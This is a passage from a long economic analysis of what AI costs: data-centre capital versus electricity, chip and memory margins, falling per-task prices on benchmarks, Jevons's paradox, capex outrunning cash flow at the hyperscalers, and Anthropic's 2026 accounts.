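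The least certain input is how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment has to pay for itself in three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Companies disagree in their accounts about which is more realistic. But electricity is only 5% of the cost in the first case and 8% in the second, so AI costs far more than its electricity in both.

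### What automation would have to make cheap

None of this directly refutes Altman, because he was describing a future in which machines build the data centres. For that future, today's prices show only what the machines would have to make cheaper.

Replacing construction workers with robots would save little money. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the Abilene site at $32 billion and the workforce at a few thousand people for around two years. If 4,000 workers each cost $150,000 a year, their labour comes to $1.2 billion, or less than 4% of the total. Robots on the building site could save time, which is valuable when chips are waiting in warehouses. To save much money, they would have to replace labour in the factories that make transformers and servers and in the mines that supply them.

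*Chip makers' margins* leave far more room to cut costs. In Bernstein's late 2025 breakdown, AI chips made up 39% of the capital cost of a data centre, and Nvidia's gross profit alone was about 29%. The foundry that manufactured the chips received about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or around 3%. Even free fabrication would therefore barely reduce the buyer's cost unless Nvidia also lowered its prices.

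Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%, so it spent about $25 to supply each $100 of products. Operating expenses, which include designing the next chips, were only 8% of revenue, and the company kept 67% as operating income. Most of the gross margin is therefore profit that a strong enough competitor could take away. This is the best support for Altman's forecast in the current figures, because it means a big part of the cost of AI doesn't pay for labour or materials.

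Competition has so far had a limited effect on costs. Bernstein compared Nvidia's racks with racks built around custom chips, whose designers earn margins of around 50%. The custom racks reduced total capital cost by only about 19%. Buyers who switch still pay for the memory, networks, cooling, generators and buildings.

*Memory* has been getting more expensive. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to feed it data, and Nvidia buys this from companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that memory accounts for $2 million of the rack's cost, more than five times as much as in the previous model. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein estimates the same rack's cost at $9.1 million, including $3.2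 million for memory and storage. Bernstein expects the price of the latest kind of HBM to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027, and expects Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers.

That increase would add about $750,000 to the cost of a rack. A gigawatt of facility power supports about 3,560 Vera Rubin racks, so the site would cost $2.7 billion more to build, or about $640 million more each year. That yearly amount is more than the electricity bill in Epoch AI's model.

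Memory costs are also cutting into Nvidia's margin. In August 2026 the company forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January, then settle at 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year. fnnews (2026) linked the forecast to a surge in memory prices that MarketWatch called "extreme". Huang said that Nvidia, after absorbing higher costs, had chosen to lower expectations at once (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). By November rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

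A lower margin of this kind doesn't help the people who buy AI, because the money Nvidia loses goes to its suppliers, which are charging more. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen further in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. High prices should eventually lead memory makers to build more factories, and automated construction might speed this up. But the shortage can move to another part, as it has already done, and whoever makes the scarce part can then charge far more than it costs to produce.

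*The return that investors require* is the last large item. With the lifetimes above, the owner of the model data centre would need about $5.6 billion a year just to recover the purchase price. The other $2.2 billion of the capital charge is the investors' return, which is almost four times the electricity bill. Robots cannot reduce this return directly, although cheaper equipment would reduce the amount invested. Lenders might accept a lower return if AI became a safe business, or ask for a higher one if everybody wanted to borrow at once.

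The following table combines Epoch AI's model with Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's profit. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Yearly cost per GW of IT power | Multiple of the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 14 |
| Nvidia earns no gross profit | $5.9 billion | 10 |
| Investors accept no return | $4.3 billion | 7 |
| Remaining hardware and buildings cost half as much | $2.5 billion | 4 |
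| They cost a tenth as much | $1.1 billion | Just under 2 |

Even the second row is extreme, since a company with no gross profit could not pay its engineers. The table also leaves out the profits of memory makers and other suppliers, which competition could reduce. Still, removing the two largest kinds of profit closes only about half of the gap. Closing the rest would require equipment that costs a tenth of its present price to make, which only something like Altman's robot factories could plausibly achieve. His conclusion follows from his premise if the automation reaches the whole supply chain and competition makes suppliers pass the savings on. At present, capital cost per gigawatt is rising, and Bernstein puts it 17% higher for Vera Rubin than for Blackwell.

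Most of the cost of solar or nuclear power also comes from building equipment. Robots that could make cheap data centres could presumably make cheap solar panels, so the price of electricity would fall too. If data centres and electricity both became ten times cheaper, AI would still cost fourteen times as much as its electricity.

### Electricity as a moving floor

Better chips are the main reason that computing gets cheaper, but they do not necessarily bring its cost closer to the cost of electricity. Divide the yearly cost of a data centre by the work it does, and do the same for its electricity bill. The ratio between them is:

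(capital charge + electricity + other costs) ÷ electricity

AI hardware does about 40% more work per watt each year, which reduces the electricity needed for a given calculation by about 29%. If a gigawatt of new hardware costs the same as a gigawatt of old hardware, the capital charge for that calculation also falls by about 29%, so the ratio stays at 14.

Nvidia's claims for its new Vera Rubin rack follow this pattern, with electricity and total cost per token falling by about the same factor. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that the rack produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its Blackwell rack, at about a tenth of the cost per token. Nvidia probably chose a task that suits the new system for this comparison.

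The gain in raw computing capacity is much smaller. Bernstein's figures imply that a gigawatt can power about 5,900 Blackwell racks or 3,560 Vera Rubin racks, which use more power. Each Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the capacity of a Blackwell rack, so the site has about 2.1 times as much. Each calculation therefore uses 52% less electricity, but its capital cost falls by only 44% because the site is more expensive to build. Computing becomes much cheaper with Vera Rubin, but electricity makes up a slightly smaller share of the cost.

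So convergence with the cost of electricity is a poor test of whether AI is becoming cheap. AI could become a thousand times cheaper, so that most people stop thinking about the price, and still cost fourteen times as much as its power. Altman's claims about abundance could therefore come true even if his claim about electricity does not. The forecast that AI will get more expensive when electricity does implies a small increase, because doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of the model data centre by only 7%.

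A glut of computing capacity could bring the price of AI close to the cost of its electricity without any robots. A company that has already paid for its chips makes money on any sale priced above its running costs, which are mostly electricity and maintenance. If the industry built far more capacity than customers wanted, competing owners might cut prices almost to that level. AI would be very cheap for a while, but the owners would not recover what they had spent, and few would buy more chips until prices rose.

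### Costs outside the model

Epoch AI's model describes a typical American data centre owned by a hyperscaler and connected to the grid. A developer that builds its own gas plant has to add the cost of the plant and its spare turbines. The model also assumes that the owner pays no sales tax on equipment, because most states exempt data centres. A 6% tax on $26 billion of servers and networks would add about $370 million a year, equal to almost two-thirds of the electricity bill. Some states may reconsider the exemption after the votes against data centres in November 2026.

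*Idle capacity* matters more. The 71% in the electricity calculation is a measure of how much power the equipment draws, not how much paid work it does. A chip that sits idle at night costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. If customers use only half of the available hours, the capital cost of each useful hour doubles. Electricity becomes a smaller share of the total cost, since idle chips draw less power. Companies can fill some idle hours with training or research, but customers must still pay for that work in some other way.

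Research and training need a lot of compute. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest went on experiments, failed attempts and models they never released. In 2025 only about a third of the industry's compute served users. If revenue from those users had to pay for all the compute, each H100-equivalent hour of inference would have to bring in about $2.35 instead of 78 cents. The higher figure is 43 times the cost of the electricity used to answer the requests.

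An AI company must also pay for researchers, sales and customer support. Epoch AI's estimate of labour costs includes only the people who run the data centre, and Bernstein expects even the largest sites to need only eight to ten of them. That seems very low, but several hundred would still add less than 1% to the total. The people who design the models cost far more, and a company needs them however cheap its data centres become. As the company grows, it can spread their pay over more customers, so this part of the cost of each answer may fall quickly even if salaries do not.

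## Price records: how far AI has become cheap to use

The prices customers pay for tokens and subscriptions can fall much faster than the cost of a data centre, because developers keep finding ways to get the same answer from less computing. Researchers can check Altman's claim of a tenfold fall every year against price lists going back to 2021.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

In March 2025 Epoch AI made such a check with six benchmarks, or standard tests, of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chat. For each one, the researchers picked a score that a well-known model had reached. They then listed every later model that matched the score at a lower price than any model before it, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

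ln *P* = *a* − *bt*

*P* is the price per million tokens and *t* is time in years, so the price falls by a factor of *e*ᵇ each year. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and Epoch AI averaged the two prices, giving input three times the weight of output.

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost 12 cents per million tokens, scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The fitted trend shows the price of matching GPT-4's score falling 40-fold a year. Across all the tests and scores, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Some of these rates are based on only four prices. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they generate so many tokens that an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

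To include reasoning models, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. For a test of fixing real software bugs, the paper estimated a factor of 4.7 a year from only 13 usable prices. The 90% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen.

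The newest estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which covers five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents a question.

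Altman's tenfold is therefore a fair summary for tests like these. It is a poor guide to what any particular customer will save.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first company to reach a level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. A study of recently reached scores will therefore find a much faster fall than a study of older ones. A business that already gets by with an old, cheap model will save relatively little.

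The cost of reaching a given score also fell faster in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, than in games, by a factor of 7 to 10. One possible reason is that *distillation*, which means training a small model on the worked solutions of a large one, suits mathematics better than chess. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, benchmark prices exaggerate how quickly AI is getting cheaper for ordinary work.

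Gundlach and colleagues also split the price fall into its causes. Anyone can run an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, so its price should stay close to the cost of the computing. They took the extra fall among closed models as the effect of shrinking profit margins, and divided the rest by the yearly improvement in chip prices. For GPQA Diamond this gives:

5.3 ≈ 1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (better methods)

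For mathematics, lower margins account for a factor of about 2.5 and better methods for a little over 3. Better methods therefore explain most of the price fall in science, but in mathematics competition contributed nearly as much. Some methods counted as better shift cost from inference to training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times as much compute to train it.

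### Prices per token and per task

Most published prices are per token. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 of them and found that a given model's price fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all the progress came from new models that did more for a similar price. After adjusting for capability, as statisticians do for computers, Zhu estimated that prices fell about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error. The adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar long-run rates. Token prices fell 47% a year for cheap models (halving every 1.1 years) and 36% a year for mid-priced ones (halving every 1.55 years).

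Roodman's thirteenfold fall is 92% a year, much faster than the fall in Zhu's index. They differ partly because Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model that can do the job. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above a fixed capability, prices still fell by just 37% to 57% a year. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of tokens in each answer. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI. Each token from the newer model cost around three times as much, yet the total cost fell by two-thirds. An index of token prices would show this as a price rise unless it adjusted for the newer model's ability.

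Agents can raise the cost of a task. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports that a coding or research agent uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply. The following table applies that ratio to a reply of 2,000 tokens, input and output combined. The current prices come from CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026), averaged using three input tokens for every output token.

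| Job | Price per million tokens | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, GPT-4, March 2023 | $37.50 | 2,000 | 7.5 cents |
| Chat reply, GPT-5.6 Luna, now | $0.45 | 2,000 | 0.09 cents |
| Agent job, GPT-5.6 Luna, now | $0.45 | 2 million | $0.90 |
| Agent job, Claude Opus 5.5, now | $8.00 | 2 million | $16 |

Luna's tokens cost 1/83 as much as GPT-4's did, but the agent job costs 12 times as much as the old chat reply. A job gets more expensive whenever its token use grows by a larger factor than the token price has fallen. For Opus 5.5, the price has fallen by a factor of 4.7, so a job that uses more than 4.7 times as many tokens costs more than before.

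The example somewhat overstates the cost. Agents often reread the same material, and providers charge much less for text they have stored, or *cached*. An agent also does a bigger job than a chatbot. For the same task, the consultancy Gartner estimates that an agent uses only 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot, according to CBINEWS's *AI推理越来越便宜，你的Agent却越来越贵* (2026). At 30 times as many tokens, Luna would cost under three cents, still less than GPT-4 did.

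Buyers can't easily predict these costs, since the same agent task can take 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. The software around a model also affects the cost. In one experiment that Nexithon Technologies cites, researchers cut the cost per task by 41% by changing only the program that directs the models.

There is still little data on the price of completed tasks. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per task, but had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. The series also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. Because of these limitations, it can't refute Roodman's result. Roodman's tests used short questions and games, so they are weak evidence about long office tasks.

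### The price of the best model

Customers who want the best model have faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as token prices fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the new record-holder uses 100 times as many, running it costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per question. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

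After an AI first manages a task, repeating it soon becomes cheap. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. If the price fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $500 two years later. But by then the company paying for it may want something new that costs $50,000, so its AI bill can keep rising even as each ability gets ten times cheaper every year.

### Amazon's Ergo and the cost of failure

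On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65.4% of tasks on a test made from the company's own software work and kept out of the training data, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Ergo did so at a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

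Suppose Opus costs $1 per attempt and Ergo costs 10 cents. Dividing by the success rates gives $1.17 per completed task for Opus and 15 cents for Ergo, so the saving is nearly eightfold. But someone must find and repair the failures. If each failure costs *h* dollars, the two models cost the same overall when:

0.10 + 0.346*h* = 1 + 0.147*h*

That gives *h* ≈ $4.50, the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. If *h* is higher, Opus is cheaper overall, even though it costs ten times as much to run. If the buyer has automatic tests that catch failures, it is better to try Ergo first and send the failed tasks to Opus. This costs about 45 cents per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, and should complete at least as many tasks.

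Ergo also shows how much the choice of test matters. It scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, against 71.3% for Opus, but it scored 20 points below Opus on Amazon's private test. Anyone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that the price of Opus-level coding had just fallen sharply.

The saving also depends on the task. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran the same podcast-summary agent once with each model. The run cost $1.04 with Opus and 21 to 35 cents with Ergo, so Opus cost three to five times as much. Ergo generated 23% more tokens but produced a shorter result, and it verified 20 links, compared with 32 for Opus. This was a single comparison by one developer, but it measured the cost of a finished task, which few benchmarks do.

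### Jevons, coal and DeepSeek

If AI gets cheaper, total spending on it and the power it uses could rise or fall. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons made the classic argument that greater efficiency increases total use. More efficient engines and furnaces make coal more profitable to use, he argued, so people build more of them and put them to new uses. Many of his contemporaries had hoped that efficiency would make Britain's coal last longer. In Scotland, ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total use of coal rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so they must have been making about 30 times as much iron.

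Jevons's claim is stronger than the ordinary rebound effect. If the energy per task falls tenfold and people run five times as many tasks, total energy use still halves, though the rebound cancels almost half of the expected saving. Total use rises only if the number of tasks grows more than tenfold.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, after DeepSeek's cheaply trained models became famous. They fell because many people thought efficient models would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that greater efficiency would make use soar, as in Jevons's paradox. Nvidia's sales and the cloud companies' investment have since grown, so he was right about the direction. But this growth doesn't prove that low prices were the cause, since models also became much more capable over the same period. A customer who would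 not have bought a poor coding agent at any price may pay a lot for a good one.

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford use the same paradox to warn that efficient models will not by themselves reduce AI's environmental harm. They argue that studies of data centres' direct energy use miss the indirect effects of what people do with AI, and that the outcome also depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms. This usefully corrects both sides of the DeepSeek argument, because it makes the size of the rebound something to measure. Jevons showed that efficiency can raise total use, though his followers sometimes write as if it always does.

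### From shortage to price cuts in 2026

In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all had more demand for AI capacity than they could meet, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). In late March some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made sessions count faster towards the limit at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had also lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks. OpenAI began to close its video service Sora while its coding assistant grew to four million developers a week.

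The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told the magazine why companies limited use instead of charging more. A flat fee works for email because a heavy user costs little more to serve than a light one, but someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much. Heim thought the companies preferred to ration so that everyone could keep using the product. When a subscriber gets half as much for the same $20, the price has in effect doubled, but the list price stays the same. Rents for AI chips would be a more direct sign of scarcity, and Todd thought compute prices might be rising.

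Anthropic's caution about buying compute had left it short of capacity. An AI company must order capacity long before it knows what customers will want, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that by the autumn the average price businesses paid per token had fallen 41% since March, according to Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that by late October this average was down 48% from its February peak, and that an index from another firm, Silicon Data, had fallen 54% since May. Customers had switched to cheaper open-weight models,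 OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and agents used more cached tokens. Switching and caching lower the average price paid per token without changing list prices, which helps explain why Zhu's index was flat during the first half of the year.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

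When the price of tokens falls by 48%, customers must use 1.9 times as many for sellers to earn the same revenue. Ramp's customers used more tokens, but their total spending on them stayed flat in August and September, for the first time in Ramp's data. So cheaper tokens could increase the use of both tokens and power, as Jevons argued for coal, while revenue stalls, which would help users but hurt lenders. Two months of data from one company's customers can't establish a trend, but they test demand better than growth in token use alone.

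### Energy per query

The same distinction between an average query and a whole task applies to energy. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and idle machines. That is close to the 0.34 watt-hours Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query.

In December 2025 the AI Energy Score project, which Luccioni helps to lead, measured the energy that open models used to answer the same written prompts. Those that reasoned before answering used about 30 times as much on average as those that did not. If an ordinary answer takes 0.34 watt-hours, Altman's figure, a reasoned one would take about 10 watt-hours at that ratio.

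Agent jobs vary too much for a single energy figure, but their price allows a rough estimate. If revenue from inference has to cover all of the industry's compute, electricity is about one forty-third of what a customer must pay. Bien's $1.04 job with Opus would include 2.4 cents of electricity, which buys about 290 watt-hours at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed in Epoch AI's cost model. That is about 850 times Altman's figure for an average query. The true amount is probably lower, because the price also has to cover staff and profit. Even so, the estimate is consistent with the IEA's view that agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. Someone who ran 20 such jobs a day would use almost 6 kilowatt-hours, about a fifth of the electricity an average American home uses in a day.

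Efficiency gains will bring this down, though perhaps more slowly than prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment in which better models delivered 3.1 times as much per unit of energy in 2025 as in 2023 on the same hardware, a gain of about 1.8 times a year. The IEA's estimate for a given task is much higher, at least tenfold a year. The difference again depends on the tasks and performance levels chosen.

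### Subsidies and profit margins

Prices can fall without costs falling. A company that charges five times what a token costs to produce, and later sells it at half its cost to win customers, cuts the price tenfold without any technical progress. But it can do this only once. At Roodman's rate, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Even if shrinking margins and subsidies accounted for a factor of ten, costs would still have fallen 220-fold, or about sixfold a year. Most of the long-run price decline must therefore come from lower costs.

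Price changes over a single year are a much less reliable guide to changes in the cost of running a model. List prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate, and Heim says a $20 subscription often doesn't cover the compute the subscriber uses. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, it may have learned to run the model at a fifth of the cost, or accepted a smaller profit to stop customers from leaving for open-weight models.

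## Company accounts: what is being spent and what revenue it needs

A company's accounts, unlike its price list, can show whether it sells AI below cost. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. That is about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, so Anthropic could have cut its prices a long way without losing money on each sale. But it also had to pay for developing new models, and its suppliers had to recover what they had spent on data centres. The fourth proposition, that growth will repay the investment, depends on whether customers will pay enough to cover those costs too.

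### Capital spending and cash flow

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its *free cash flow*, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was therefore negative. The company could still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a chip or a building over its useful life, as *depreciation*, whereas free cash flow includes the full payment when it is made.

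Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, together more than four times the shortfall. It will probably need the surplus soon, because it would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026. If its operating cash flow stayed at about $42 billion, it would fall short by $21–31 billion.

Epoch AI had expected Alphabet to reach this point around the first quarter of 2027. Its researchers took the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and fitted exponential trends. Together, the five companies' capex grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. Capex as a share of cash flow therefore grew by:

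1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38, or 38% a year

If these trends continue, the five companies' total capex will overtake their total cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A year later, they would have to fund about 28% of their capex from savings, borrowing or new shares.

The date is approximate. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the starting point, and adjusting for seasons delays it by about a quarter. Oracle's lines had already crossed by early 2026 and Amazon's were about to, but if the trends continue, Meta's will cross only in late 2027 and Microsoft's in 2028. Alphabet's crossed two quarters earlier than its trend implied, which makes it more likely that the combined lines have crossed or are about to.

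A healthy business can have negative free cash flow. All five companies were increasingly profitable, according to Epoch AI. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But Alphabet can no longer fund its expansion entirely from what its business brings in, so it depends partly on investors who believe the expansion will be profitable.

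The research firm TrendForce tracks the same five American companies plus four Chinese ones: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October it forecast that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). These totals cover all capital spending, so they include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI.

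Spending is also growing faster than the number of machines. TrendForce expects the revenue of companies that make AI servers to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion in 2027, but shipments to rise only about 36%. Revenue per server would therefore rise about 41%. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines, and part only covers higher memory prices. Some spending also goes toward advance payments to suppliers for equipment that will arrive later. So doubling capex does not necessarily double compute or power demand.

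### How much revenue a trillion dollars needs

A trillion dollars pays for about 26 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's current estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. About $684 billion of it goes on servers and networks and $316 billion on buildings and power equipment. Applying the capital recovery factors from Epoch AI's cost model gives:

servers and networks: $684 billion × 0.24 ≈ $164 billion a year

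buildings and power equipment: $316 billion × 0.13 ≈ $41 billion a year

The owners therefore need about $205 billion a year to recover their investment and earn a return. Electricity, maintenance and other operating costs raise this to about $224 billion.

Customers have to pay more than that, because the companies that sell AI also have to pay for researchers, salespeople and offices. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made a small operating loss in that period, so a company like it would break even when compute takes close to 55% of revenue. If the whole industry had the same cost structure, each trillion dollars of data centres would need about $407 billion of sales a year ($224 billion ÷ 0.55). If compute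 could rise to 75% of revenue as the companies grew, about $299 billion would be enough.

Only sales to final customers should count towards the revenue that AI spending needs. When a bank pays Anthropic for Claude, Anthropic passes some of the money to Google for computing, and Google passes some of that to its suppliers. Adding up the revenue of all these companies would count part of the bank's payment more than once.

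Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If OpenAI's revenue were about the same, an assumption made only for convenience, the two together would have about $136 billion a year. This total excludes what Google, Microsoft, Meta and others earn from their own AI products, which is hard to separate from their other income.

Much of the equipment bought in 2026 has yet to earn anything, so comparing $136 billion with this year's capex would be unfair. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. If all of that went on AI, it would need $189 billion of sales a year, which is somewhat more than the two companies' revenue. The spending of the next two years is much harder to cover. From 2025 to 2027 the nine companies would spend about $2.95 trillion. Epoch AI's proportions suggest that data centres containing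 $479 billion of AI servers cost about $700 billion in total, so perhaps three-quarters of the capex is for AI. That makes about $2.2 trillion, which would need almost $900 billion of sales a year once all the equipment is in use.

Revenue would have to grow six- to sevenfold from its level in autumn 2026. Over two years, that means multiplying sales by about 2.5 each year. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in the past year, so this is far from impossible, but few businesses that large have kept up anything like that pace. Falling prices make it harder, because if they halved each year, token use would have to grow about fivefold a year.

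### Sequoia's and Bain's versions

David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, made this argument famous in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He started from Nvidia's expected yearly sales of AI chips, about $150 billion. He doubled that figure because chips were about half of the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the chips could earn a 50% margin. This put the yearly revenue needed at $600 billion. Even with generous guesses at what the large technology companies might earn from AI, Cahn found a gap of $500 billion. OpenAI, the largest seller at the time, had revenue of about $3.4 billion a year. An earlier version of the essay, from September 2023, had reached $200 billion by the same steps.

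Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must generate over their lifetime, although many people have read it as a yearly target. The yearly and lifetime figures are the same if the industry buys the same number of chips every year. Under his rule, $1 trillion of data centres must generate $2 trillion of revenue over their lifetime. This is close to the calculation above, in which sales of $407 billion a year for five and a half years come to $2.2 trillion.

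Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter is $463 billion at a yearly rate, so Cahn's rule now gives a required revenue of about $1.85 trillion, triple the figure in his essay. Actual revenue has grown much faster, and Anthropic's alone is now 20 times what OpenAI's was in mid-2024. The largest seller's revenue has risen from less than 1% of the requirement to about 4%, though the gap between the two has widened by over $1 trillion. Cahn was right that the industry had far too little revenue in 2024 to justify its spending, but the shortfall did not soon force the spending to stop.

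In September 2025 the consultancy Bain forecast that the world would need 200 GW of compute by 2030, and that the industry would spend about $500 billion a year building it. Cloud companies have usually put about a quarter of their revenue into new capacity, so Bain calculated that this spending would require about $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if companies moved their remaining in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested the savings AI brought to areas such as sales and customer support, Bain expected the industry to be $800 billion short.

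The nine companies in TrendForce's forecast are already spending almost twice as much as Bain expected for 2030, though not all of it on AI. At Bain's ratio, spending $957 billion a year would require $3.8 trillion of revenue. A ratio from a mature business is a poor guide to a company that doubles in size every year, because that company has to build for next year's customers. That reasoning holds only while the industry keeps growing that fast. Bain also left out money that customers might spend on AI instead of wages, which is now the main source of revenue the industry hopes for.

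### Anthropic's accounts

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to judge AI developers' finances from leaks and interviews. Anthropic's prospectus, known as an S-1 after the form American regulators require, is much better evidence. The company filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
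| First | $4.7 billion | | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

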